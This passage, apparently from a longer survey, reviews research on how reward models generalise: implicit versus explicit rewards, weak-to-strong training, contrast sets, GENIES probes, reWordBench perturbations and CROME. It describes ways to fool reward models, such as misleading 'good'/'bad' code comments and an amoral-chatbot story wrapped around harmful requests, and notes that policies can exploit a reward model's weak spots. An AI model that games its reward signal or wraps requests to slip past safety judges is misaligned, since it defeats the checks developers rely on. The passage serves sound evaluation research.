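$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

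Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

The constant cancels in the margin between two answers, so developers can put the first term into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly. After training, the same term can score any answer, and is called the implicit reward model.

For example, suppose training raises the probability of each of an answer's 500 tokens by 2% and leaves the rival answer's probability unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit margin in favour of the first answer is $0.1 \times 500 \times \ln 1.02 \approx 0.99$. Every token contributes to the score, including those that affect only style.

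Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the explicit model was the more accurate of the two in 52% of comparisons, so neither had an advantage. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. Across the different training and test conditions, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

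They also tested prompt shift and response shift separately. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same labellers judging both. For response shift, they kept the prompts, generated new responses with a different language model, and had GPT-4 label them. The implicit model did worse in both tests.

The difference also affected the trained policy. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model in rounds, labelling its new answers with either an explicit or an implicit reward model. After two rounds, the policy's win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. In 2026, Zhou and Li found a similar gap between two models from the Tulu 3 family. The explicit one ranked 62.7% of their pairs correctly and the implicit one 55.4%.

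This looks like underspecification, since both kinds of model fit the original data about equally well. One plausible cause of the difference is that the implicit score depends on how likely the policy is to produce each token, which makes it sensitive to any change in wording.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Le and colleagues study weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a more capable model (the student) learns from the labels of a less capable one (the teacher). Researchers use this setup to model people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. If the student becomes more accurate than the teacher, it has learned to avoid some of the teacher's mistakes.

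The researchers used three datasets for helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three for harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). A small language model, the teacher, learned from the correct labels on half of a dataset's training pairs and then labelled the other half with probabilities. A larger model of the same family, the student, learned only from those probabilities. The teacher had 1 billion parameters in one family and 1.7 billion in the other, and the student had 8 billion in both. The researchers tested each student on its own dataset and on the two others for the same value, without training it on those two.

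Three measures compare the student's accuracy with the teacher's. The raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the original dataset. The out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on a new dataset. The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy the student lost, relative to its teacher, on the original dataset.

The results for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 illustrate the problem. SEAM is an earlier method in which the strong model writes reasons for each judgement and the weak model chooses the final label.

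| Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary student | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student with SEAM | 58.4% | 62.9% | 70.1% |
| Student with ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model with correct labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The ordinary student beats its teacher on HelpSteer3 but does little better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. Always choosing the longer answer would do better on Anthropic Helpful, where the longer answer is preferred in about 59% of pairs. SEAM improves on the teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but loses 15.67 on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer score is −5.72.

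Harmlessness shows a similar pattern. One Qwen student, trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with an extra loss that encourages confident predictions, scored 1.23 points higher than its teacher on that dataset but 0.39 points lower on Anthropic Harmless. An older measure divides the first gain by the gap between the teacher and a large model trained on correct labels. It gives this student a score of 1,537.5%, which is so high because the gap was only 0.08 points.

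Changing the dataset doesn't always lower accuracy. Large Llama models trained on correct labels from RAIL ranked 96.5% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs correctly, compared with 89.3% for models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF ranked only 64.9% of Anthropic Harmless pairs correctly. The clarity of the pairs and the consistency of their labels may matter as much as how closely the test dataset resembles the training data.

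A reward model can also transfer well because the datasets share a spurious cue. In all three harmlessness datasets, the preferred answer is usually the shorter one. It is longer in only 43% of pairs in Anthropic Harmless, 38% in PKU-SafeRLHF and 34% in RAIL. A reward model that partly relied on brevity would therefore keep some of its accuracy on each new dataset. Unlike GENIES, this kind of test couldn't show that brevity was the reason.

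### Keeping the student close to its original representation

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset damages knowledge that the student already had. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the student from before training and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{weak labels}} + \lambda\,\big(D(x,A) + D(x,B)\big),$$

where $D$ is the average squared difference between the internal states of the student and the frozen copy, taken over the tokens of the answer at the final layer. They chose $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ after trying three values on HelpSteer3 and then used it everywhere. Developers can discard the frozen copy after training, so the penalty has no cost when the reward model is in use.

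For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised accuracy by 6.7 points on Anthropic Helpful, 3.1 on UltraFeedback and 1.9 on HelpSteer3. To test what information the students' internal states contained, the researchers trained a linear classifier on them with correct HelpSteer3 labels. It ranked 60.0% of Anthropic Helpful pairs correctly using the ANCHOR student's internal states and 55.1% using the ordinary student's. The ANCHOR student had therefore kept more of the relevant information through training, or at least kept it in a form that a linear classifier could use more easily.

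Simpler ways of limiting change in the network gave smaller or less consistent improvements. In the same HelpSteer3 setting, stopping training early raised the gain over the teacher on Anthropic Helpful from 1.5 to 3.8 points, while ANCHOR raised it to 8.2. Penalising changes in the network's weights instead of its internal states gave a larger gain than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback (9.0 points against 7.9), but only half ANCHOR's gain on Anthropic Helpful.

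Across both model families and all six datasets, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. This count slightly overstates ANCHOR's advantage because the comparisons overlap. Each of the 12 combinations of model family and training dataset contributes one raw gain, two out-of-distribution gains and two net transfer scores, and a net transfer score equals the out-of-distribution gain whenever the student hasn't fallen behind its teacher on the original dataset. On accuracy alone, ANCHOR came closest to a large model trained on the test dataset's correct labels in 11 of 24 transfers, with ties counted as fractions, which was still more than any other method.

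ANCHOR failed outright when a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, 2.6 points below its own teacher. Strengthening the penalty or applying it to middle layers made the result worse. The large model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels also scored below the small teacher, at 58.4% against 59.4%. The two groups of labellers may have wanted different things, in which case learning HelpSteer3's standard more closely would take the model further from Anthropic's, and no penalty on internal states could fix that.

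On new datasets, ordinary students were on average 6.37 points less accurate than large models trained on the correct labels for those datasets. The researchers attribute 1.15 of these points to the teacher's mistakes and the other 5.22 to the change of dataset, because those 5.22 points remained when the student's training labels were correct. ANCHOR reduced the loss from the teacher's mistakes to 0.23 points but left the much larger loss from the change of dataset. It mainly made weak labels nearly as useful as correct ones from the same dataset, rather than making a reward model work across datasets.

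### The same answers to different requests

In Zhou and Li's benchmark, RMGAP, the prompt alone determines which answer is right. Seven language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 questions that varied in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model then wrote a request that only that answer fitted. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery suits someone drafting legal documents, while a long, chatty explanation suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Each request also has two paraphrases, which are used to test whether a reward model's ranking of the answers depends on the wording.

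A reward model passes the best-of-N test on a request if it scores the fitting answer above the other three. Guessing and ignoring the request both succeed 25% of the time, because a model that ignores the request always puts the same answer first, and each of the four answers is right for one request in four. The best of the 24 models reached 49.27%, so it made some use of the request but still chose a wrong answer more than half the time. One scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 25.15%, no better than guessing.

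The most accurate model was Qwen3-235B, a large language model prompted to rank all four answers. However, it gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a request only 16.3% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best scalar model, was almost as accurate, at 49.16%, and gave the same ranking 58.0% of the time. Random rankings would agree about 0.2% of the time, since four answers have 24 possible orders.

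The Skywork model has a pairwise accuracy of 70%. If its errors were independent, it would rank the fitting answer above all three alternatives $0.70^3 \approx 34\%$ of the time. It does so 49% of the time, which means that its errors are concentrated in certain requests, a pattern that pairwise accuracy alone would not show.

RMGAP's 222 safety questions test preferences about style rather than the boundary of harm. Zhou and Li chose harmless questions that sound alarming and discarded any set of answers that included a refusal. The remaining answers are all acceptable and differ in style. The best scalar model ranked 73.2% of pairs of these answers correctly, about the same as for ordinary chat. That is mildly reassuring, since the model still usually favoured the style the user wanted when the topic sounded alarming. But language models wrote all the requests and answers, so results for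 real users could differ.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the policy

Developers care about these scores mainly because they hope a more accurate reward model will train a better policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a new benchmark of 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other skills. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so chance accuracy on these is again 25%.

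In one study, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers from one language model. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it picked. Benchmark score was much less closely linked to the quality of policies trained by reinforcement learning, each using one of 17 reward models. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality.

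Some high-scoring reward models did badly when used to train a policy. The policy improved much less when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy's, or was trained on prompts unlike those used to train the policy. The researchers advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the top reward model.

The policy's optimisation may explain the contrast between the two experiments. When picking from 16 answers, the reward model scores only text that the starting model would produce anyway, whereas reinforcement learning shifts the answers towards ones that the reward model scores wrongly.

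In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to rank answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained a copy of that model with DPO on each set of rankings. They put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. After 12,190 votes, four of the nine copies ranked slightly below the original model, though the differences were within the margin of error.

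Of the measures the researchers compared, pairwise accuracy on earlier human votes best predicted a copy's rating, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. But the comparison covered only nine reward models, so a standard 95% interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many measures inflates the figure. The copies also learned only from the original model's own answers, so the experiment is closer to picking the best of 16 answers than to reinforcement learning.

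A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the result slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy in training can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. The difference in correlation is too small to establish this with nine models. But if they are right, a reward model with a high average and a few weak areas could train a worse policy than one that is moderately good throughout.

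### What an average hides about boundary cases

Test sets often leave out the pairs most informative about boundary cases. Frick and colleagues removed conversations that a moderation system had flagged as potentially harmful and excluded tie votes from their accuracy figures. Le and colleagues dropped pairs whose answers had equal ratings. Malik and colleagues kept their safety questions conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. These choices make sense for a test that needs one right answer, but they favour clear cases.

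*RewardBench 2* includes 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups must be larger than the spread among the correct answers. The leading models scored between about 67 and 91 out of 100 on this part. The questions test whether a reward model avoids arbitrary preferences between equally good answers, but they don't cover cases where values conflict.

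Typical pairs outnumber boundary pairs in tests that include both. Suppose 5% of a test's pairs are boundary pairs and a reward model ranks 98% of the others correctly. Its overall accuracy is 95.6% if it ranks the boundary pairs at random and 94.1% if it gets four out of five of them wrong. Someone comparing two models on a leaderboard would probably consider that difference minor. Two models with the same overall accuracy could also rank many of the boundary pairs in opposite orders.

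A reward model can have zero expected calibration error (ECE) overall and still be badly overconfident on boundary cases. Suppose it is 90% confident in its ranking of each of 1,000 response pairs. It ranks 855 of the 900 typical pairs correctly (95%), but only 45 of the 100 boundary pairs (45%). Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is zero even though it does worse than guessing on the boundary pairs. Calculating accuracy and ECE separately for the boundary pairs would expose this, but someone must first identify those pairs without relying on the model's confidence.

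For contested cases, the ECE also depends on how the testers label them. Suppose 60% of judges favour the permissive answer to each of a set of requests like the father's. If the testers label each request with the majority's answer, a reward model that correctly predicts 60% each time has an ECE of 40%, while one that predicts 95% has an ECE of 5%. If each label comes from one randomly chosen judge instead, the ECEs are 0% and 35% respectively.

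*Judging with Confidence* (2025) fine-tuned language models that act as judges to predict how people's preferences are split, instead of giving a single verdict. The best method rewarded the judge according to the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. It reduced the mean squared error for Gemma-2-9B to 0.0764, a large improvement over the untrained judge. But the square root is 0.28, so a typical prediction was still off by roughly 28 percentage points. An error of that size could make a six-to-four split look nearly unanimous. *RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates reward models that give a range of probabilities, for instance from an ensemble, and penalises ranges that exclude the true share of people who prefer a response. Testers seldom know that share and must estimate it from the labels. With one label per pair, they can do this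 only by pooling many pairs, which again mixes boundary cases with typical ones.

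## Tests that separate a value from the features that accompany it

Editing test examples helps identify the features a reward model's scores depend on, whereas a drop in accuracy on a second dataset doesn't. If an edit makes an answer harmful and its score stays the same, the score doesn't depend on harm. If swapping a few words for synonyms reverses a ranking, the scores depend on something besides the value.

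### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner et al., 2020) recommends that people who build language datasets also edit some of the test examples by hand. Each edit is small but usually changes the correct label. An example and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it labels every example in the set correctly. The share of sets it passes is its contrast consistency.

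The edits are meant to fill gaps in the data. In one dataset, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. A model can therefore do well by treating these words as evidence that the second sentence doesn't follow. Held-out examples don't expose this shortcut because they have the same gap, but an edited example can.

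Consistency can be a much stricter measure than accuracy, because a model passes a set only if it judges every item in it correctly. Suppose a model judges 90% of items correctly and the items come in sets of four. If its errors are independent, it passes $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of the sets. It passes only 60% if no set contains more than one error, and 90% if every set with an error has all four items wrong.

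In the earlier example of the birthday letter, imitation and deception always went together in the training data. A contrast set of four requests separates them:

| Request | Imitation | Deception | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter in her late father's voice, for herself alone | Yes | No | Comply |
| A letter in his voice, to convince her brother that he left her the house | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
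| A letter in her own name that tells her brother the same lie | No | Yes | Refuse |
| A letter in her own name about her memories of him | No | No | Comply |

A reward model that penalises imitation ranks the responses correctly only for the second and fourth requests, the only kinds in its training data. It therefore fails the set with 50% accuracy, while a reward model that penalises deception passes.

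Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested leading models of the time on them. The language model BERT, fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, correctly classified 93.8% of the original reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones. It classified both versions correctly in 77.8% of cases, about the lowest figure possible given the two accuracies. BERT therefore hardly ever misread both versions of a review, and its typical mistake was to give them the same verdict.

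A program that analyses grammar did far worse, passing only 17.3% of the sets, although it had scored over 95% on a standard test of grammatical analysis. It had to identify which word a phrase modifies in sentences such as "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". The researchers concluded that it mostly relied on the words before the phrase and ignored the phrase itself.

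Edited examples might simply be harder, so the researchers took four of the tests themselves, using examples that other team members had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the edited versions, while the models' scores on the same four datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points. Greater difficulty therefore explains some of the models' drop, but not most of it.

Contrast sets can show that a model's boundary is in the wrong place near a given example, but a pass shows only that the boundary is right at the few points tested. Gardner and colleagues describe this as having "only negative predictive power".

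### Transfer across subjects and failure on traps

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, applied a similar idea to whole datasets. They trained reward models on one dataset to judge which of two responses followed an instruction better, then tested them on another. They did this for 69 pairs of datasets, using reward models built from language models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, mostly from Meta's LLaMA family.

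Some of the 69 shifts are extreme but only change the subject, difficulty, language or quality of the examples. The others are probes, designed so that one response follows the instruction and the other has a feature that usually accompanies following it.

A reward model may fail on new data because it never learned the subject or because its training did not bring out what it knows. To separate these, Clymer and colleagues defined elicitation as

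$$E = \frac{S}{T},$$

where $S$ is the model's accuracy on the new dataset after training on the old one, and $T$ is the best accuracy they could reach by training on up to 650 examples of the new task. When the target dataset had a spurious cue of its own, they calculated $T$ on a version without the cue.

A 30-billion-parameter model trained to judge Python programs reached 84% accuracy on questions about US history. This was an elicitation of 87%, which implies that $T$ was about 97%. Guessing would give an elicitation of about 52%, because half of all guesses are right, so training on Python took the model nearly three-quarters of the way from guessing to its best possible score. Elicitation was 75% for transfer from easy visual puzzles to very hard ones, and 96% for transfer from ordinary Python to a version with altered syntax.

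It would be natural to conclude that the reward models had learned a general concept of following instructions. The probes suggest otherwise. In one of them, a user asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, adding that a reply in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the reply in capitals. Models trained on the same narrow subjects that had transferred well elsewhere gave these results:

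| Training data | Probe | Accuracy | Best accuracy ($T$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 91.9% |
| Python | Common misconceptions | 58.8% | 93.9% |
| Python | Requests for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 95.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 100% |
| Visual puzzles | Repeating a user's mistake | 94.4% | 96.8% |

The values of $T$ show that the same language model could learn every one of these distinctions from suitable examples, so where it failed, it failed to generalise from the original ones. The last row shows that generalisation does not always fail, since the model learned from visual puzzles not to repeat a user's mistake, even though the two tasks have no obvious connection.

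Adding a few examples of the new kind to the training data sometimes fixed the problem. When 6 of the 650 training pairs came from the probe about repeating mistakes, accuracy on that probe rose sharply. But in the length test, where the better response was always the shorter one in training and always the longer one afterwards, the model kept misjudging the new pairs even when they made up 10% of the training data. The length result fits the earlier calculation, in which a small share of separating pairs moved the boundary only slowly, but the success with six pairs shows that the required share varies greatly between features.

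### The link with low perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a response of $n$ tokens it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token $i$ before seeing it. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if every token had a probability of one tenth, it is 10. Familiar phrasing has a low perplexity.

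Clymer and colleagues compared their reward models with a rule that needs no preference training and simply picks the more predictable response, meaning the one with lower perplexity. Across the 69 shifts, the accuracy of the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model correlated with the rule's accuracy at $r = 0.7$. The model chose the more predictable response on 70% of test pairs, but the response labelled as following the instruction on only 66%.

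This is odd because a reward model has no built-in tendency to favour predictable text. Its final layer starts from random weights, and reversing the training labels would reverse its rankings. $T$ was close to 100% on most tasks and hardly correlated with how well the reward models generalised, which makes it less likely that the explanation is that both methods do well on tasks within the language model's capabilities.

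Low perplexity might instead be a spurious cue. Choosing the lower-perplexity response was correct in 78% of training pairs for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probes, so a reward model could have learned this rule from the data. If so, models whose training data fitted the rule best should have repeated its mistakes most often, but they did so only slightly more, with a correlation of 0.2. The researchers also trained models on data in which the rule was usually wrong. The link between the two accuracies then disappeared, whereas it should have turned negative if the models had learned to prefer unpredictable text. These extra datasets were narrow, so the models may have relied on other cues in them.

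Clymer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning favours features that are common in pre-training text, such as the manner of a helpful or agreeable person, and that these features tend to coincide with low perplexity. They describe their evidence as weak. If they are right, developers could partly predict from the pre-training data which of several rules that fit the fine-tuning data equally well a reward model will learn.

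Larger models generalised better across the extreme shifts, but on average they did no better on the probes. They also shared more of their mistakes with the perplexity rule. The models all date from 2023 and differ in size by at most a factor of ten, so the trend may not extend to much larger reward models. Still, the result shows that reward models can improve on average on shifted data without getting better at separating a value from the features that accompany it.

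### Other ways to train the judge

The benchmark that gives GENIES its name consists of 15 of the hardest shifts. Clymer and colleagues tried seven tuning methods on them, from ordinary fine-tuning to methods that read a judgement off the language model's internal states. They scored each method by differential elicitation,

$$D = \frac{S - Z}{T},$$

where $Z$ is the accuracy of the perplexity rule. A method that matched $T$ on all 15 shifts would average 48%.

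The best method, Mass Mean Shift, averaged 12%, compared with 4% for ordinary fine-tuning and −1% for guessing. It is a prototype rule based on the difference between the average internal states for good and bad responses. It was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on held-out examples from the training datasets (86% against 94%) but did better on the hard shifts. A prototype rule can therefore generalise better than ordinary fine-tuning, although this doesn't show that fine-tuned reward models use such a rule.

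Much of the difference comes from the length test. On that test, guessing had a differential elicitation of 0.52 and Mass Mean Shift did somewhat better, at 0.63. Ordinary fine-tuning had 0.00, which means the fine-tuned model's accuracy was close to zero.

Mass Mean Shift was close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15 shifts. When users asked for a wrong answer, the published figures imply that its accuracy was about 10%, because it nearly always chose the correct answer instead. If good responses in the training data are usually true, the direction from bad responses to good ones includes truth as well as instruction-following.

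GENIES treats obedience to the instruction as the value and everything else as a correlate. A developer who cares about honesty might not want a reward model to favour false answers on request. The test still shows whether the model learned to favour truth or obedience, because nothing in the training data ranked truth above obedience.

### Changing the wording but not the meaning

A test can also change features that should not affect the correct ranking. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 such changes to answer pairs from RewardBench. Some use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on either side of each text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors, or have a language model paraphrase the prompt and both answers. The rest are specific to mathematics, code or safety.

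The researchers compared rankings rather than raw scores. Quotation marks might reasonably lower an answer's score on grounds of style, but they would lower both answers' scores, so the better answer should still rank higher. The researchers tested seven scalar and three generative reward models that were near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after each change for three scalar models and, in the last column, a generative one.

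| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 91 → 92 | 79 → 77 | 92 → 91 | 95 → 95 |
| Slips to a neighbouring key | 91 → 87 | 83 → 66 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 83 → 68 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 83 → 63 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
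| Swapped answer formats in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 91 → 71 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| Misleading comments in code | 93 → 22 | 80 → 39 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| A story about an amoral chatbot around a harmful request | 91 → 90 | 93 → 79 | 87 → 32 | 92 → 89 |

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer", so a model can tell them apart by format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the smaller Skywork model's accuracy fell by more than 20 points, so part of its original score came from recognising the box. InternLM2's accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that it was checking the solutions or using some other cue.

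Code comments allow an even cleaner comparison. When the researchers added "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the faulty one, the smaller Skywork model chose the correct program only 22% of the time. When they added "bad" to both programs, its accuracy stayed at 93%. The model was therefore using the content of the comments as evidence about the code, rather than being confused by their presence. This is reasonable if a programmer wrote the comments honestly, but it fails badly if a policy can write its own.

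Paraphrasing hurt three of the four models more than typos did, even though typos make a text harder to read. This may be because a single language model wrote all the paraphrases, which would make the two answers more alike in style and remove cues that had helped the reward models. Some paraphrases may also have removed the flaw that made one answer worse, which would make the label wrong. Wu and colleagues checked only small samples by hand, so the 16-point drop for the smaller Skywork model probably overestimates the effect of harmless rewording.

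Different models had different weaknesses. On harmful requests, the accuracy of a generative model built on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters fell from 91% to 8% when the requests were placed inside the story about the amoral chatbot, while the smaller Skywork model lost a single percentage point. After 18 of the 28 changes, the scalar model that had been the most accurate no longer was. Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score would therefore often miss the most robust one.

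### Two faults that need different edits

If an edit changes the correct label but the score does not respond, the reward model is insensitive to the value. If an edit leaves the correct label unchanged but the score shifts, the model is oversensitive, meaning it responds to something other than the value. Both kinds of edit are needed because a model can pass one test and fail the other. A model that gave every answer a score of 3 would pass any paraphrase test, while one that reacted strongly to every change in a text might detect each harmful edit but also change its score over a misplaced comma.

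*Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested process reward models, which score the steps of a worked solution, by attaching unchanged solutions to different mathematical questions. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B correctly lowered its score, typically by about 0.8, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B still gave high scores. Rewording the questions would not have revealed this insensitivity to the question.

The result of a test also depends on how strong the edit is. *DynaCF* (2026) proposes rewriting the preferred answer to neutralise its formatting, length or tone, then recording both the change in the margin and whether the ranking flips. The earlier reward model, which relied three times as heavily on alarming wording as on harm, had a margin of 4 on a typical pair. If an edit made both answers equally alarming, the margin would fall to 1 and the better answer would still win. A count of flipped rankings would therefore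 miss the fault, but the margin change of 3 would reveal it. An edit that made the better answer more alarming than the other would lower the margin to −2 and flip the ranking.

*DynaCF* sets a pair's sensitivity to zero when no valid rewrite exists. This is convenient for training but risky for evaluation, because an untested pair then counts as unaffected. The pairs that are hardest to rewrite may well be those in which style and value are hardest to separate. For example, warmth is part of what makes a condolence message good.

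Editing answers gives better evidence about spurious cues than correlations do. Long answers may score highly across a dataset because they contain more useful information, but if padding an answer with repetition raises its score, the cause must be length or something else the padding introduced. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and checks whether the scores move as predicted. The method needs no correct label, so researchers could also use it to find out what raises a reward model's scores in cases where people disagree.

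### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also tried to make reward models less sensitive to wording. They had a language model paraphrase every answer in HelpSteer2 and added a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. For an answer $y$ with human score $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2,$$

with $\alpha = 10$. Suppose the correct score is 3 and the model gives the answer 3.0 and its paraphrase 2.5. The first term is zero, but the penalty is $10 \times 0.25 = 2.5$, so training pushes the two scores together.

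| RewardBench category | Ordinary training: original → altered | Paraphrase penalty: original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty helped with changes that had little in common with paraphrasing, such as a distracting copy of an answer placed before the prompt. It also helped more than adding the paraphrases to the training data. When each reward model chose the best of 64 responses, a language model judge preferred the penalised model's choices in up to 59% of cases.

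Safety is the exception. The drop there shrank only because accuracy on the original pairs fell by almost six points, and the ordinary model was still more accurate on the changed pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because HelpSteer2 contains no safety examples, but it has no explicit examples of code or arithmetic either, and the penalty helped with those. Another possibility is that refusals and harmful answers differ so much in wording that a model trained to ignore wording loses some of the cues that helped it tell them apart.

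*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) intervenes on a trained reward model without retraining it. Its detectors worked on types of edit they had not been calibrated on, but the paper leaves entirely new families of edits to future work. Paraphrase training has the same gap, because developers must generate the variation they want the model to ignore.

### Teaching both kinds of difference

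Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present a method called CROME that uses both label-changing and label-preserving examples. They call a feature causal if it makes an answer better or worse, as accuracy and relevance do, and spurious if it merely accompanies good answers in the data. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model lists the causal features that matter for a question. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred answer in a new pair.
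2. The developers take two answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Since neither answers it, they label the pair a tie.
3. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

For a tied pair with margin $m$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the margin is zero and rises to 1.55 when it is 3. For example, one answer about removing a wine stain might be long and neatly formatted and the other short and plain. If the question is about the capital of Peru, both are useless, and any margin between them must come from features such as length and layout. Developers don't need to know in advance which of these features their reward model exploits.

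Srivastava and colleagues compared CROME with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other prompts. These are the results for scalar reward models built on Gemma-2-9B and trained on UltraFeedback:

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
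| RewardBench, safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| reWordBench | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

A developer who looked only at the held-out pairs would have ranked CROME last. That is what one would expect if ordinary training gains a little accuracy from cues that work only within the original dataset. (The reWordBench data were not public at the time, so the researchers rebuilt the test from its description.)

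The large safety gain on the benchmark does not necessarily mean that CROME has learned a better boundary. In another test, each reward model chose among several responses to prompts from WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark. With 32 responses to choose from, attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time with CROME and 42.1% with the ordinary model, and the chosen responses refused harmless requests about equally often. Attacks succeeded more often with both models as the number of responses grew, although the increase was slower with CROME, whose rate was 32.2% with two responses.

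The assumption behind the tied pairs suits helpfulness better than harm. If one answer explains how to make a poison gas and the other politely declines, the first is still worse when both are paired with an unrelated question about Peru. Labelling that pair a tie would train the reward model to score the two equally despite the danger. UltraFeedback mainly concerns helpfulness, so such pairs may have been rare, but a developer working with harmlessness data would have to exclude them.

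CROME also depends on the language model that lists the causal features. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the advantage over RRM on reWordBench fell from 8.0 to 3.2 points for reward models that take both answers as input together. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes perfect rewrites that change one feature at a time, which no language model is certain to produce. If the language model wrongly treats caution as a mark of quality in every medical answer, the reward model will learn the same mistake from the new pairs.

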